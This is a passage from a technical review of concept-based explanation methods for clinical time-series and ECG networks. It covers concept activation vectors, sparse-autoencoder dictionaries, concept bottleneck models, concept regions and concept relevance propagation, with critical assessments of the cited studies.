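Analysts can reduce this risk by defining the concept with doctors before looking at any scores, or by adjusting it on one group of patients and testing it once on another. They should also report every version they tried. Madsen and colleagues' result on brain regions depended on a rule they picked after seeing the scores, so it needs confirmation on new recordings. People can also deliberately manipulate concept explanations to make a model look better than it is.

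### Removing a concept from the activations

The study of EEG foundation models removed measurements from the activations to find out whether the networks used them. An analyst can do the same with a single CAV by deleting the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v_C)\,v_C$$

If the output changes, the network was using something in that direction, but it may not have been the concept.

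Suppose one unit represents infection, a second represents how ill the patient is, and the network's predicted risk depends only on the second. Infected patients tend to be more ill, so the classifier might find the CAV (0.8, 0.6). For a patient with activations (1, 1), removing that direction leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The predicted risk drops because the second unit has fallen from 1 to 0.16, even though the prediction does not depend on the infection unit.

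Better examples may not fully solve this. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a setup designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the concept, and the classifier still gave some weight to other features. An unchanged output after removal is also inconclusive, because the network may represent the concept in other directions the analyst did not remove.

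Removing a concept can also create activations that the network would never produce itself. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that zero may not represent a concept's absence, and that networks behave unpredictably on unrealistic activations. Feature attributions have a similar problem when a baseline creates an impossible series. For an infection concept, moving the activations to the average of matched patients without an infection may be safer than setting them to zero. An analyst can also shift the activations by several amounts and check whether the output changes smoothly.

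Kumar and Ahuja prefer to test whether an explanation can reproduce the network's output. If concept $k$ has strength $p_k$ in an input and importance $\alpha_k$ for an output, the reconstructed output is

$$\hat y = \sum_k \alpha_k\,p_k$$

The closer this is to the real output, for every class and not just the predicted one, the more faithful the explanation.

The new measure was tested on three explanations of known quality: one copied the network's own final layer, one had the correct concepts but random importances, and one was entirely random. It ranked the three correctly. An older measure gave the second explanation a perfect score because it ignored the importances. Under another older measure, the random explanation reproduced the network's top prediction 97.6 per cent of the time, but the one copied from the final layer did so only 9 per cent of the time. The test favours the new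 measure, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as the network's final layer.

They then evaluated seven methods that automatically find concepts in image networks, using five concepts per output, and judged none of them faithful. On a task with photographs of objects, the average error in the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.20 to 0.93, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

The measure applies only to a network's final layer and to a whole set of concepts, so it cannot test a single CAV, such as one for infection. But an analyst with a set of concepts for a kidney model could use it to reconstruct each patient's logit. A large error would mean the set leaves out something the network uses or gives the concepts the wrong importances. A small error would not prove the concepts are named correctly, because a CAV that represents age can help reconstruct the output even if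 it is labeled "infection".

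## Can concepts be learned from the model instead of chosen by a person?

To build a CAV, an analyst chooses a concept and collects examples of it, along with controls. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without these, by learning patterns that recur in the network's activations. The analyst must then work out what each direction stands for.

### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more patterns than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations using a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It turns an activation vector $a$ into a list of strengths $z$, and then turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat a$ of the original:

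$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_e(a - c) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat a = W_d\,z + c$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry. TopK keeps the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The offsets $c$ and $b_e$ are learned. Training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible without changing the network under study.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), and also 2 times (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder limited to one entry can reproduce them exactly only with (0.6, 0.8). If many patients' activations lie along the line through this entry, the autoencoder will tend to learn it whether or not anyone has a name for it.

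In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on about nine million activation vectors from a large pretrained ECG network, taken from 150,000 recordings. Each vector describes a tenth of a second in one lead. The layer they studied has 768 units, and the autoencoder's dictionary has 8,192 entries, of which 128 are active at a time on average. The dictionary reproduced 97 per cent of the variation in the activations, although about a fifth of its entries went unused.

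To find out what the entries meant, the researchers took each entry's strongest activation in every ECG and measured how well it separated recordings with a given diagnosis from the rest. The best entry for left bundle branch block had an AUC of 0.98. Another entry was active at premature heartbeats and inactive during the normal beats around them. Over 16 diagnoses, the best entry for each had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single network unit. The dictionary had an advantage because it had ten times as many candidates, and the researchers picked the best ones on the same recordings they used for testing. But random noise scored close to 0.5 in the same comparison, so luck probably explains little of the difference.

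Most entries do not match a standard diagnosis, so the researchers had a language model describe them based on where in the heartbeat they were active. The language model then predicted, from the description alone, how active each entry would be on other ECGs. For 1,000 entries, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. One description reads "aVR pre-QRS notch", a small dip just before the main spike in one lead. An analyst working from a list of diagnoses would not have looked for this notch. But the description identifies only where the entry is active, not what the notch means medically, and two different entries received this name. The procedure covered only 2,991 of the 8,192 entries, because the researchers left out those that were unused, rare, almost always active or spread over many leads.

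Naming an entry does not show that a prediction depends on it, so Duan and colleagues trained linear predictors on the network's activations and removed one entry at a time. Removing the chosen entry lowered the logit for left bundle branch block by 0.62, while removing either of two control entries did not change it. This difference is partly due to how the entries were selected, because they had chosen the entry that contributed most to the logit, and one of the controls pointed in a direction that could not affect the predictor.

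### Entries with time windows and variables

An ordinary dictionary entry is only a direction, so it doesn't indicate which measurements it concerns or how long it lasts. A doctor would want to know both about an infection or a failing kidney. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TI-SAE, a method that builds this information into the dictionary.

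TI-SAE needs a network that produces a separate activation vector for every variable at every hour. (The kidney network that Mincu and colleagues studied has one vector per hour for all variables together, so the method would not work on it unchanged.) TI-SAE approximates the vector for variable $v$ at hour $t$, measured from that variable's average, as

$$h_{t,v} \approx \sum_k A_k(t)\,m_k(t)\,w_{k,v}\,p_k$$

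Here $p_k$ is the direction of entry $k$ and $A_k(t)$ is its strength at hour $t$. The weights $w_{k,v}$ are zero for all but three variables, so each entry comes with a short list of measurements. The factor $m_k(t)$ limits the entry to certain hours. It is the sum, capped at 1, of up to four bell-shaped windows, which the researchers call islands:

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

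with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. The list of variables is the same for every patient, but the windows move. One entry combines creatinine, urea nitrogen and urine output, for example, and its window might lie around hour 20 in one patient and hour 33 in another.

The dictionary has 1,280 entries with four possible windows each. For each patient, the autoencoder keeps only 128 of these 5,120 windows. They describe what the network encodes, but not what drives its prediction, so the researchers trained a separate selector that picks 64 windows per patient. Let $z$ be the network's original logit, and let $z_{\text{keep}}$, $z_{\text{drop}}$ and $z_{\text{full}}$ be the logits when the network receives only the selected windows, only the others, or all of them. The selector minimizes

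$$(z_{\text{keep}} - z)^2 + 0.1\,\max\bigl(0,\; 0.5 - s\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{drop}})\bigr)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the original logit is positive and −1 if it is negative. The selected windows should reproduce the prediction by themselves, and removing them should weaken it.

### Did the dictionary explain the predictions?

Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE on the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital. The networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. Yeo and colleagues count five architectures, but two are the same transformer with and without pretraining.

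The main test removes the highest-scoring readings, replacing each with the patient's nearest reading of the same variable, and measures how much the prediction changes. The table shows the average change over both datasets and all three tasks, where a larger change is better. TSR is a gradient method that rescales its scores by time step.

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
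|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Clustered TCAV | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

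TI-SAE had the best score on four of the five networks. The exception, STraTS, repeatedly averages its activations, which blurs the differences between variables that TI-SAE relies on. When the researchers replaced the averaging with a more common design, TI-SAE's score on the task of predicting death in MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the scores of the best methods.

TI-SAE's lead depends on how the test removes readings. When the researchers deleted readings entirely, TI-SAE came first on only two of the five networks. When they replaced readings with the variable's typical value, it came first on one, with a score of 0.099 against 0.098. They prefer to replace each reading with the nearest one because this produces more realistic records. But if a patient's creatinine stays high all day, replacing a reading with its neighbour hardly changes the record, so this test can miss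 the effect of a steady abnormality.

The clustered form of TCAV is also a poor substitute for the original, in which a person defines each concept with examples. It sorts the activations into 50 clusters, uses the centre of each cluster as a CAV, and gives every reading the score of its cluster. Its low scores are therefore little evidence of how well TCAV works with well-chosen concepts.

In further experiments on one network, the transformer without pretraining, the method's faithfulness did not come from its time windows. On deaths in MIMIC-III, the full method scored 0.149, and it scored 0.145 without the windows. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector scored 0.155, although that selector needed information about the variables that the ordinary dictionary doesn't contain. Training the selector directly on the network's activations gave only 0.038, so the selector needs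 a dictionary of some kind.

The special structure matters more for readability. In the ordinary dictionary, the ten highest-ranked entries for one patient were active in every patient, and a language model gave them contradictory labels, such as "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". TI-SAE also rewards entries whose variables belong to the same organ system. Without this reward, the share of entries with at least two variables from one system fell from 91.9 to 36.9 per cent, but the removal score rose to 0.184. The reward therefore reduces faithfulness somewhat, which the researchers accepted in exchange for a dictionary that doctors could read.

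### Do the names fit?

A language model also named TI-SAE's entries. Its input for each entry was the entry's three variables, records of patients in whom the entry was strongly active, and how much more often patients with the entry died. Four experienced clinicians then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no name received a 1. But the clinicians did not agree closely about individual names. Some objected to "cardiogenic shock", for example, because the three variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

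The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model, so they judged whether a name fitted that evidence, not whether the network uses the concept. Some of the evidence is odd. An entry named for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients are prone to acidosis or because of a quirk in the data. An entry for stable circulation includes a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

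Yeo and colleagues also had a language model write two explanations for each of 50 patients, one based on TI-SAE's named entries and the other on the readings with the highest integrated gradients. The clinicians judged by majority vote that the TI-SAE version described clinical concepts better in 39 cases and worse in four. On faithfulness to the underlying analysis, 42 of the 50 comparisons were ties.

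Most of this advantage came from the names. In a follow-up with a language model as the judge, TI-SAE without its names won 24 comparisons and lost 23. When a language model first summarized each patient's highest-scoring readings as concepts, integrated gradients won 39 to 11. A language model can therefore also turn an ordinary feature attribution into fluent medical concepts, whether or not the network represents them.

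A learned dictionary can also vary between training runs. The researchers trained three dictionaries on the same network, changing only the random seed, and paired up similar entries. In 77 per cent of the pairs, the entries shared at least two of their three variables, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. But the paired entries' activity across patients had a correlation of only 0.41. Two entries could both look like "kidney injury" and still be most active in different patients. A hospital that retrained the dictionary might get a different explanation for the same prediction.

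### Learning concepts without the activations

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the input series rather than to the network's activations. The autoencoder turns the series into a few active concepts and then rebuilds the series from them. The network is meant to produce nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. The method can therefore explain a commercial model whose internal layers are secret.

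To measure a concept's influence, TimeSAE changes the concept's strength, generates the corresponding series and runs the network on it. This is the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues, applied to a learned concept instead of a labelled one. Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks two concepts correctly by effect if the generated series are accurate enough. The accuracy required depends on the true difference between the two effects, which is unknown for real data. They report that TimeSAE performs better than existing explanation methods on eight datasets.

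Like other methods that work only from a network's inputs and outputs, TimeSAE cannot show information that the network encodes but does not use. Its concepts describe patterns in the data that may affect the output, but the network may not represent them in the same form.

### Models that predict through named concepts

Developers can build a network that has to use concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. It first predicts named concepts from its inputs and then computes its output from those concepts.

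In *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes using Domain-Knowledge driven Intermediate Concepts*, Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues built a concept-based model to predict death in intensive care within the next 24 hours. Its concepts are organ-failure scores, which doctors already use to rate each organ system from 0 to 4. The model uses 87 hourly measurements to predict each future score and its relevance, multiplies the two, and combines the results into a risk of death. A doctor can then see that a patient's risk has risen because the model predicts breathing failure, instead of going through a list of blood values. As the predicted risk rose, the model gave more weight to predicted failure of the lungs, heart and liver.

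Kumar and colleagues checked the relevance scores by dropping one concept at a time, and the scores matched the fall in predicted risk. The design makes this match likely, since relevance directly multiplies the score. The design still has an advantage over a CAV, because the developers know how the concepts enter the prediction and do not have to infer it from gradients.

*ConceptTS* gets its concepts from a language model. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, used it to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing. The language model proposes concepts such as "cold" or "calm air" and writes a short program that labels the training data for each one. The forecasting network then learns to predict the probability $p_c$ of each concept and passes on a mixture of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent":

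$$p_c\,e_c^{+} + (1 - p_c)\,e_c^{-}$$

A few dozen concepts cannot represent every detail, so the network also has a bypass that sends some information around them. A penalty controls how much the network uses the bypass. The table shows the average forecast error at one site, in micrograms per cubic metre, with and without the bypass.

| Penalty on the bypass | Error of the full model | Error with concepts alone |
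|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the model as competitive based on a setting where its forecasts depend heavily on the bypass, which has no named concepts. At that setting, its error is 12.71, only 3 per cent above the best conventional method's 12.34. When the model relies almost entirely on its concepts, its error is 24 per cent above the best method's.

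Even without the bypass, the concepts may carry more information than their names suggest. Reversing every concept raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, as expected when the forecast has no other information about the inputs. Replacing the network's probabilities with the correct yes-or-no labels also raised the error, to 23.3. The researchers suggest that the probabilities express degrees, such as "very cold" as opposed to "slightly cold". The probabilities could also carry information unrelated to temperature, which the experiment does not rule out.

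Steady rises and falls were the hardest concepts for the network to learn. The researchers attribute this to the labelling programs, which work from summary statistics such as the mean and slope. Naming a trend in advance therefore doesn't ensure that a network will recognise it.

These models also cannot explain a network that a hospital already uses. Developers would have to train a replacement, and its explanations would apply only to the replacement. If they made "female" one of its concepts, they would be teaching it to predict sex, whether or not the old network did so.

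### Would a learned dictionary contain an entry for sex?

CADENCE can also match entries to labels for attributes that are not among a network's inputs. An ECG does not include the patient's age, but Duan and colleagues took ages from the linked hospital records and found an entry with an AUC of 0.83 for age. The records also include sex, which could be matched in the same way, but it is not on their list of concepts.

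Such a search would need the same precautions against chance and confounding as a CAV for sex. Chance is a bigger problem here because about 6,500 dictionary entries are in use, and around 320 of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test by luck.

A failed search would be weak evidence that the network doesn't encode sex, because information about an attribute can be spread over many entries. In CADENCE, the best single entry for an enlarged left ventricle had an AUC of only 0.68, but a classifier that used all the entries reached 0.87. A sparse autoencoder also learns to reproduce the activations, so an attribute that accounts for little of their variation may not get its own entry.

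TI-SAE would be even less likely to have a dictionary entry for sex. A network could infer sex from haemoglobin, creatinine and height together, but TI-SAE assigns these to three different categories. It discourages entries that mix categories, which makes its dictionary readable for doctors.

Learned dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. An auditor could go through the entries that most affect a model's predictions and find something unexpected, such as the insulin in the acidosis entry. When the concept is sex, the auditor already knows what to look for and needs each patient's recorded sex to recognise the right entry. With those labels, training a CAV is simpler, and the CAV can draw on the whole layer instead of a single entry.

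## How can the two kinds of explanation be used together?

A doctor can learn from a concept score that a pattern such as infection is building up inside a network, but not which of the patient's measurements produced it. Mincu and colleagues suggest using feature attributions to find which inputs moved the concept score, for example which vital signs reflect the infection that doctors are treating with antibiotics. They did not test this idea.

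### From "infection" to the readings behind it

Every attribution method needs a single number to explain. Normally that number is the predicted risk, $F_t = h_l(a_t)$. For a concept, it can be the distance that the activations extend along the CAV:

$$s_C(t) = a_t \cdot v_C = f_l(x_{1:t}) \cdot v_C$$

Occlusion then replaces the reading of feature $d$ at an earlier hour $u$ with its baseline and records how far $s_C$ falls. The gradients for the risk and for the concept are

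$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_{u,d}} = \nabla h_l(a_t) \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x_{u,d}}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_C(t)}{\partial x_{u,d}} = v_C \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x_{u,d}}$$

if we leave aside the later layers' own memories. The only difference is that the CAV takes the place of the output's gradient. A recurrent network carries earlier hours forward, so every reading up to hour $t$ gets its own score, and the result is again a table of hours and features.

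An invented patient has a fever at two o'clock, a fast heart rate at three, and an antibiotic order and a high creatinine reading at four. The network has a layer with two units, the CAV for infection is (0.6, 0.8), and the logit equals the first unit. Everything is linear, so occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores.

| Input | Change in the two units | Score for infection | Score for the logit |
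|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 2 p.m. | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heart rate, 3 p.m. | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Antibiotic order, 4 p.m. | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine, 4 p.m. | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (2.3, 0.4) | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The infection score comes mostly from the fever, then from the heart rate and the antibiotic order. Creatinine contributes nothing to the infection score, although it accounts for about a third of the logit.

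Chaining the two explanations together would be a mistake. The conceptual sensitivity of the logit is 0.6, so infection raises the risk, and a fast heart rate raises the infection score by 0.4. Multiplying these numbers would attribute 0.24 of the logit to the heart rate. But the heart rate also moves the activations in another direction that lowers the logit by 0.24, so it has no net effect on the risk. An analyst who wants to know whether a vital sign affected the prediction still needs the ordinary feature attribution.

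The choice of concept score also affects the attributions. Mincu and colleagues' alignment score, tCA, divides by the length of the activation vector, so an input unrelated to infection can lower the score by lengthening the vector. In the example, the plain alignment is 0.73. Setting creatinine to its baseline shortens the vector and raises the alignment to 0.94, so creatinine would get a score of −0.21 and look like evidence against an infection. The score $s_C$ avoids this problem because it isn't divided by the vector's length. To explain a change since yesterday, the analyst can attribute the difference between today's $s_C$ and yesterday's.

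Attributing the concept score would also be a good way to check the CAV. The alignment with Mincu and colleagues' antibiotics concept rose shortly before the kidney injury, either because an infection was developing or because the CAV partly represented severe kidney injury. If creatinine and urine output had the highest scores for the concept, that would point to kidney injury, while high scores for temperature and breathing rate would point to infection. If the drug orders had nearly all of the score, the CAV would mostly repeat the rule that selected its examples. Mincu and colleagues' gradient ranking for one patient on antibiotics can't settle this because it explains the predicted risk, not the alignment.

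### Concepts that form a region

A CAV assumes that a flat boundary separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, since the network was not trained to separate the concept. Their example is an image network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. It can distinguish the four animals well even if no flat boundary separates the two striped animals from the other two. The same could happen with the concept of infection if pneumonia and a urinary infection produce quite different activations.

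They therefore represent a concept as a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. To measure how strongly an activation vector $a$ belongs to the concept, they compare its closeness to the $N$ concept examples, $a_n^+$, and the $N$ controls, $a_n^-$:

$$\rho_C(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^-), \qquad \kappa(a,a') = e^{-\gamma^2 \lVert a-a' \rVert^2}$$

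The kernel $\kappa$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly. The result, $\rho_C$, is the concept density. Suppose the tiger lies at (1, 1), the zebra at (−1, −1), the lion at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1). With $\gamma = 1$, the density for "stripes" is 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. It is 0 in the middle and close to 0 far away from all four, so a density near zero can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that the network's activations are unlike any of the examples.

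The region itself comes from a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel to draw a curved boundary. The TCAR score is the share of a class whose activations fall inside the region:

$$\text{TCAR}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : f_l(x) \in \text{region of } C\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Despite its name, this score measures something different from TCAV. It contains no derivative of the output, so it describes how often the concept is present in a class and not whether the network uses it. (Crabbé and van der Schaar do describe a version of conceptual sensitivity for regions, in which the gradient of the density replaces the CAV.)

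To find the inputs behind a concept, they apply an ordinary attribution method to $\rho_C(f_l(x))$. With a method such as integrated gradients, the scores add up to the density at the input minus the density at the baseline. A positive score means that the input moved the activations towards the concept examples. They can't attribute the support vector classifier's output this way because it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. If the kernel is a dot product, the density increases in the same direction everywhere, and the calculation becomes the CAV score attribution that Mincu and colleagues proposed.

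### The test on heartbeats

Crabbé and van der Schaar tried the method on a public collection of heartbeats, each a series of 187 readings from a single lead. Their network classified each beat as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four categories of abnormal beat that cardiologists had labelled: premature ventricular, supraventricular, fusion and unknown. For each concept, they used 200 examples and 200 controls, tested on new beats, and repeated this ten times. The region classifiers were more accurate than linear ones for all four concepts, especially in the deeper layers.

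They then compared the scores with the true share of each class that had the concept. The correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV. TCAV was at a disadvantage because it measures the direction of a concept's influence, which need not match how common the concept is. Each correlation also comes from only eight pairs, since there were two classes and four concepts. Still, the result shows that the regions recognised the concepts well. For example, the TCAR scores reflected the rarity of fusion beats, which the TCAV scores did not.

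The attributions for the concepts differed greatly from those for the network's prediction. Across the heartbeats and two image collections, integrated gradients for a concept had a correlation between -0.25 and 0.25 with integrated gradients for the prediction. Attributions for different concepts were also mostly unrelated to each other. An analyst therefore can't substitute a map of the prediction for a map of the concept. But random scores would also have had low correlations, so this test can't show whether the concept maps are right.

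An experiment on medical records provides a better check, although the records are not time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using data from 171,942 men. Its inputs included two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope, but not the cancer's grade from 1 to 5, which doctors calculate from those two scores. Classifiers recognised each grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. When the researchers attributed the grades to the inputs, the two Gleason scores ranked as the most important overall, which is correct because the grade depends only on them. An equivalent test on hospital time series could use a concept calculated from a few known measurements, such as an organ-failure score.

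### Tracing a prediction through part of the network

Attributing a concept score shows which inputs moved the concept, whether or not the concept affected the prediction. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from the prediction and keeps only the part that passes through a chosen place in the network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If unit $i$ supplies $z_{ij}$ of the total input $z_j$ to unit $j$, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance $R_j$:

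$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

CRP adds a filter. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every unit to zero except those in a selected set $\theta$, then continues down to the inputs:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j \cdot [\,j \in \theta\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if unit $j$ is in the set and 0 if not. The result is an attribution map for one unit's contribution to the prediction, and the map's scores add up to that contribution.

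In the invented infection network, the second unit has no relevance because the logit doesn't depend on it. The heart rate therefore scores zero, which avoids the false inference that heart rate affects risk through infection. The first unit has a relevance of 2.3, which CRP divides into 1.0 for temperature, 0.5 for the antibiotic order and 0.8 for creatinine. These scores are correct, but a unit that combines fever, antibiotics and kidney function has no obvious name.

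CRP needs no concept examples, so someone has to name the units afterwards. Achtibat and colleagues look for the inputs in which a unit was most relevant to a given output, and crop them to the relevant part. They prefer this to the usual practice of choosing the inputs that activate the unit most, because a strongly active unit may contribute little to the prediction.

They demonstrated the method on heartbeats from 47 people, using a network that sorted beats into five categories with 89 per cent average accuracy. In one premature ventricular beat, the ordinary attribution map highlighted a steep fall in the signal and a slight rebound. CRP linked these sections to particular units and traced the relevance back to an earlier layer. One unit that responded to the fall drew on two units in that layer, one for the upper part of the fall and one for the low stretch after it.

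The researchers also found that unit 41 in the later layer was on average the most relevant for premature ventricular beats, though it accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the total relevance. They apparently had trouble naming this unit. In the text, they describe it as detecting a high peak followed by a valley, which fits the medical description of these beats, but in a figure caption they call it "low, rising signal".

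Wolff, Ammar and Demler (2026), in *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions*, applied CRP to atrial fibrillation across two whole ECG collections. Their network had an AUC of 0.96. They ranked the units in its final layer by average relevance and kept only the top 25, less than 0.5 per cent of the layer. The AUC stayed about the same, so those 25 units were enough to detect the condition. They don't report whether 25 units picked at random would have done nearly as well, which is possible if many units carry the same information.

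A clinical expert then examined some of the units. The network's reasoning was understandable for single ECGs, but across the collections, units in the middle of the network often combined several medical concepts. Wolff and colleagues suggest training networks to keep concepts separate. A learned dictionary could also help, especially one that lists the variables and hours for each entry, because the analyst could trace relevance through its entries instead of through units.

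### Where attribution maps and concept tests agree

A simpler way to combine the two kinds of explanation is to run them separately on the same network and compare the results. Wagner and colleagues did this for their two ECG designs. They made one map per diagnosis by cutting the recordings into beats, lining the beats up at the R-peak, and averaging the gradient maps of the 100 recordings for which the network was most confident. Their concept tests used rules that cardiologists already apply.

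| Diagnosis | Where the maps were highest | Concept tested |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged left ventricle | R-peaks in chest leads V5, V1 and V6 | R-peak in V5 plus S-wave in V1 above 3.5 millivolts |
| Past heart attack, lower wall | Q-waves in limb leads II, III, aVF and aVL | Abnormal Q-waves |
| Past heart attack, front wall | Start of the QRS complex to the R-peak in V1 and V2 | Abnormal Q-waves |
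| Left bundle branch block | R-peak in V1 | QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds |

In both designs, each concept raised the probability of its own diagnosis in nearly every layer tested. For heart attacks, the two kinds of explanation agreed closely. The Q-wave is the small dip before the R-peak, and a deep or wide one is a common sign of an old heart attack. The maps highlighted the right part of the beat in the right leads, and the concept test showed that an abnormal Q-wave counts in favour of the diagnosis. The maps alone could not have shown this, because they give the size of the gradient but not its direction.

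For an enlarged ventricle, the concept test supported the cardiologists' sum of two waves, but this doesn't prove that the networks add the waves. Patients with a high sum usually have tall R-peaks, so a network that ignored the S-wave would probably respond to the same CAV. An analyst could test this by comparing patients with equally tall R-peaks but different S-waves.

The concept test was most useful for left bundle branch block, where nobody could have read the width of the QRS complex from the map. This evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because Wagner and colleagues chose each rule for how well it identifies its diagnosis. Many of the examples with a wide QRS complex therefore probably came from patients with left bundle branch block. Without controls matched on diagnosis, the CAV may largely represent the diagnosis, which would make the positive result almost inevitable.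 A stricter test of whether width matters would take its examples only from patients with other conditions that widen the complex, such as right bundle branch block.

Some of the less expected results are more convincing. A high sum of the R-peak and S-wave lowered the predicted probability of a heart attack, which makes sense because R-peaks often shrink after a heart attack. A high sum did not consistently lower the predicted probability of a normal ECG, which is plausible because many healthy people also have one.

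Averaging beats also removes anything that varies from one beat to the next, so the averaged maps can't show that a network relies on an irregular rhythm. A concept test can be used to check for this, although its result for irregular timing changed when other researchers retrained their network.

The maps can in turn suggest which concepts to test. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise heart attacks without labels for which wall of the heart was affected, then sorted the patients into two clusters. Clusters based on attribution maps matched the front and lower walls with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the heartbeats themselves and 61 per cent for the network's activations. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose the clustering settings. Putting every patient in the larger group would have scored 64 per cent,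 slightly more than the activations did. An analyst who finds such a cluster could use its members as examples of a new concept.

### Both explanations in one chart

Jang and Jo's *ExECG* software shows both kinds of explanation on the twelve-lead printout that doctors normally read. It shades the trace according to the attribution scores, reports which concepts were significant, and overlays a generated counterfactual ECG.

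Besides studying atrial fibrillation, Jang and Jo used it on a network that estimates blood potassium levels. Too much potassium makes the T-wave tall and pointed, widens the QRS complex, and lengthens the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P-wave to the start of the QRS complex. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient highlighted the T-wave. Grad-CAM and its variants spread their scores more widely. Of the four concepts tested, only "abnormal T-wave" had TCAV scores clearly above 0.5, and it did so in every layer.

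The attribution maps and the concept test therefore both indicate that the T-wave matters, but neither shows how. An abnormal T-wave can be tall, flat or upside down. In the counterfactual, the T-wave became more pointed, the QRS complex widened and the PR interval grew longer as the estimated potassium level rose. The attribution maps had not shown that the PR interval mattered, and the concept test could not have, because none of the four concepts described an interval.

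This example covers a single ECG, and its reported numbers are inconsistent. The network's output rises from 0.005 to 0.54 in the text, but from 0.33 to 0.60 in the figure caption. A generated ECG can also contain changes that don't affect the network's output, so the longer PR interval may not have affected the estimate. Displaying the explanations together makes such gaps easier to notice, but *ExECG* does not connect them. It doesn't calculate which part of the trace produced the score for "abnormal T-wave".

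### Making the concepts into inputs

Another approach turns the concepts into inputs that an attribution method can score directly, so there is no need to connect two explanations. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) does this for wristbands and similar devices that record movement, heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance. Like C-SHAP, the method splits each signal into components that a formula can recombine. A movement signal, for instance, combines the constant pull of gravity with the wearer's activity. The original network needs no retraining because it still receives an ordinary signal.

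C-SHAP divides credit among the components, while this method searches for the few that are enough to preserve the prediction. Each of the $d$ components gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i + p \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; |M(x_w) - M(x)| - m\bigr)$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's original output, $M(x_w)$ is its output for the signal rebuilt with those weights, $m$ is the largest change the analyst will accept, and $p$ is the penalty for exceeding it. The first term pushes weights towards zero and the second stops the search from removing anything the prediction needs. A baseline component, taken from the average of the training data, always stays in place. Without it, removing everything would leave a heart rate of zero, which the network has never seen.

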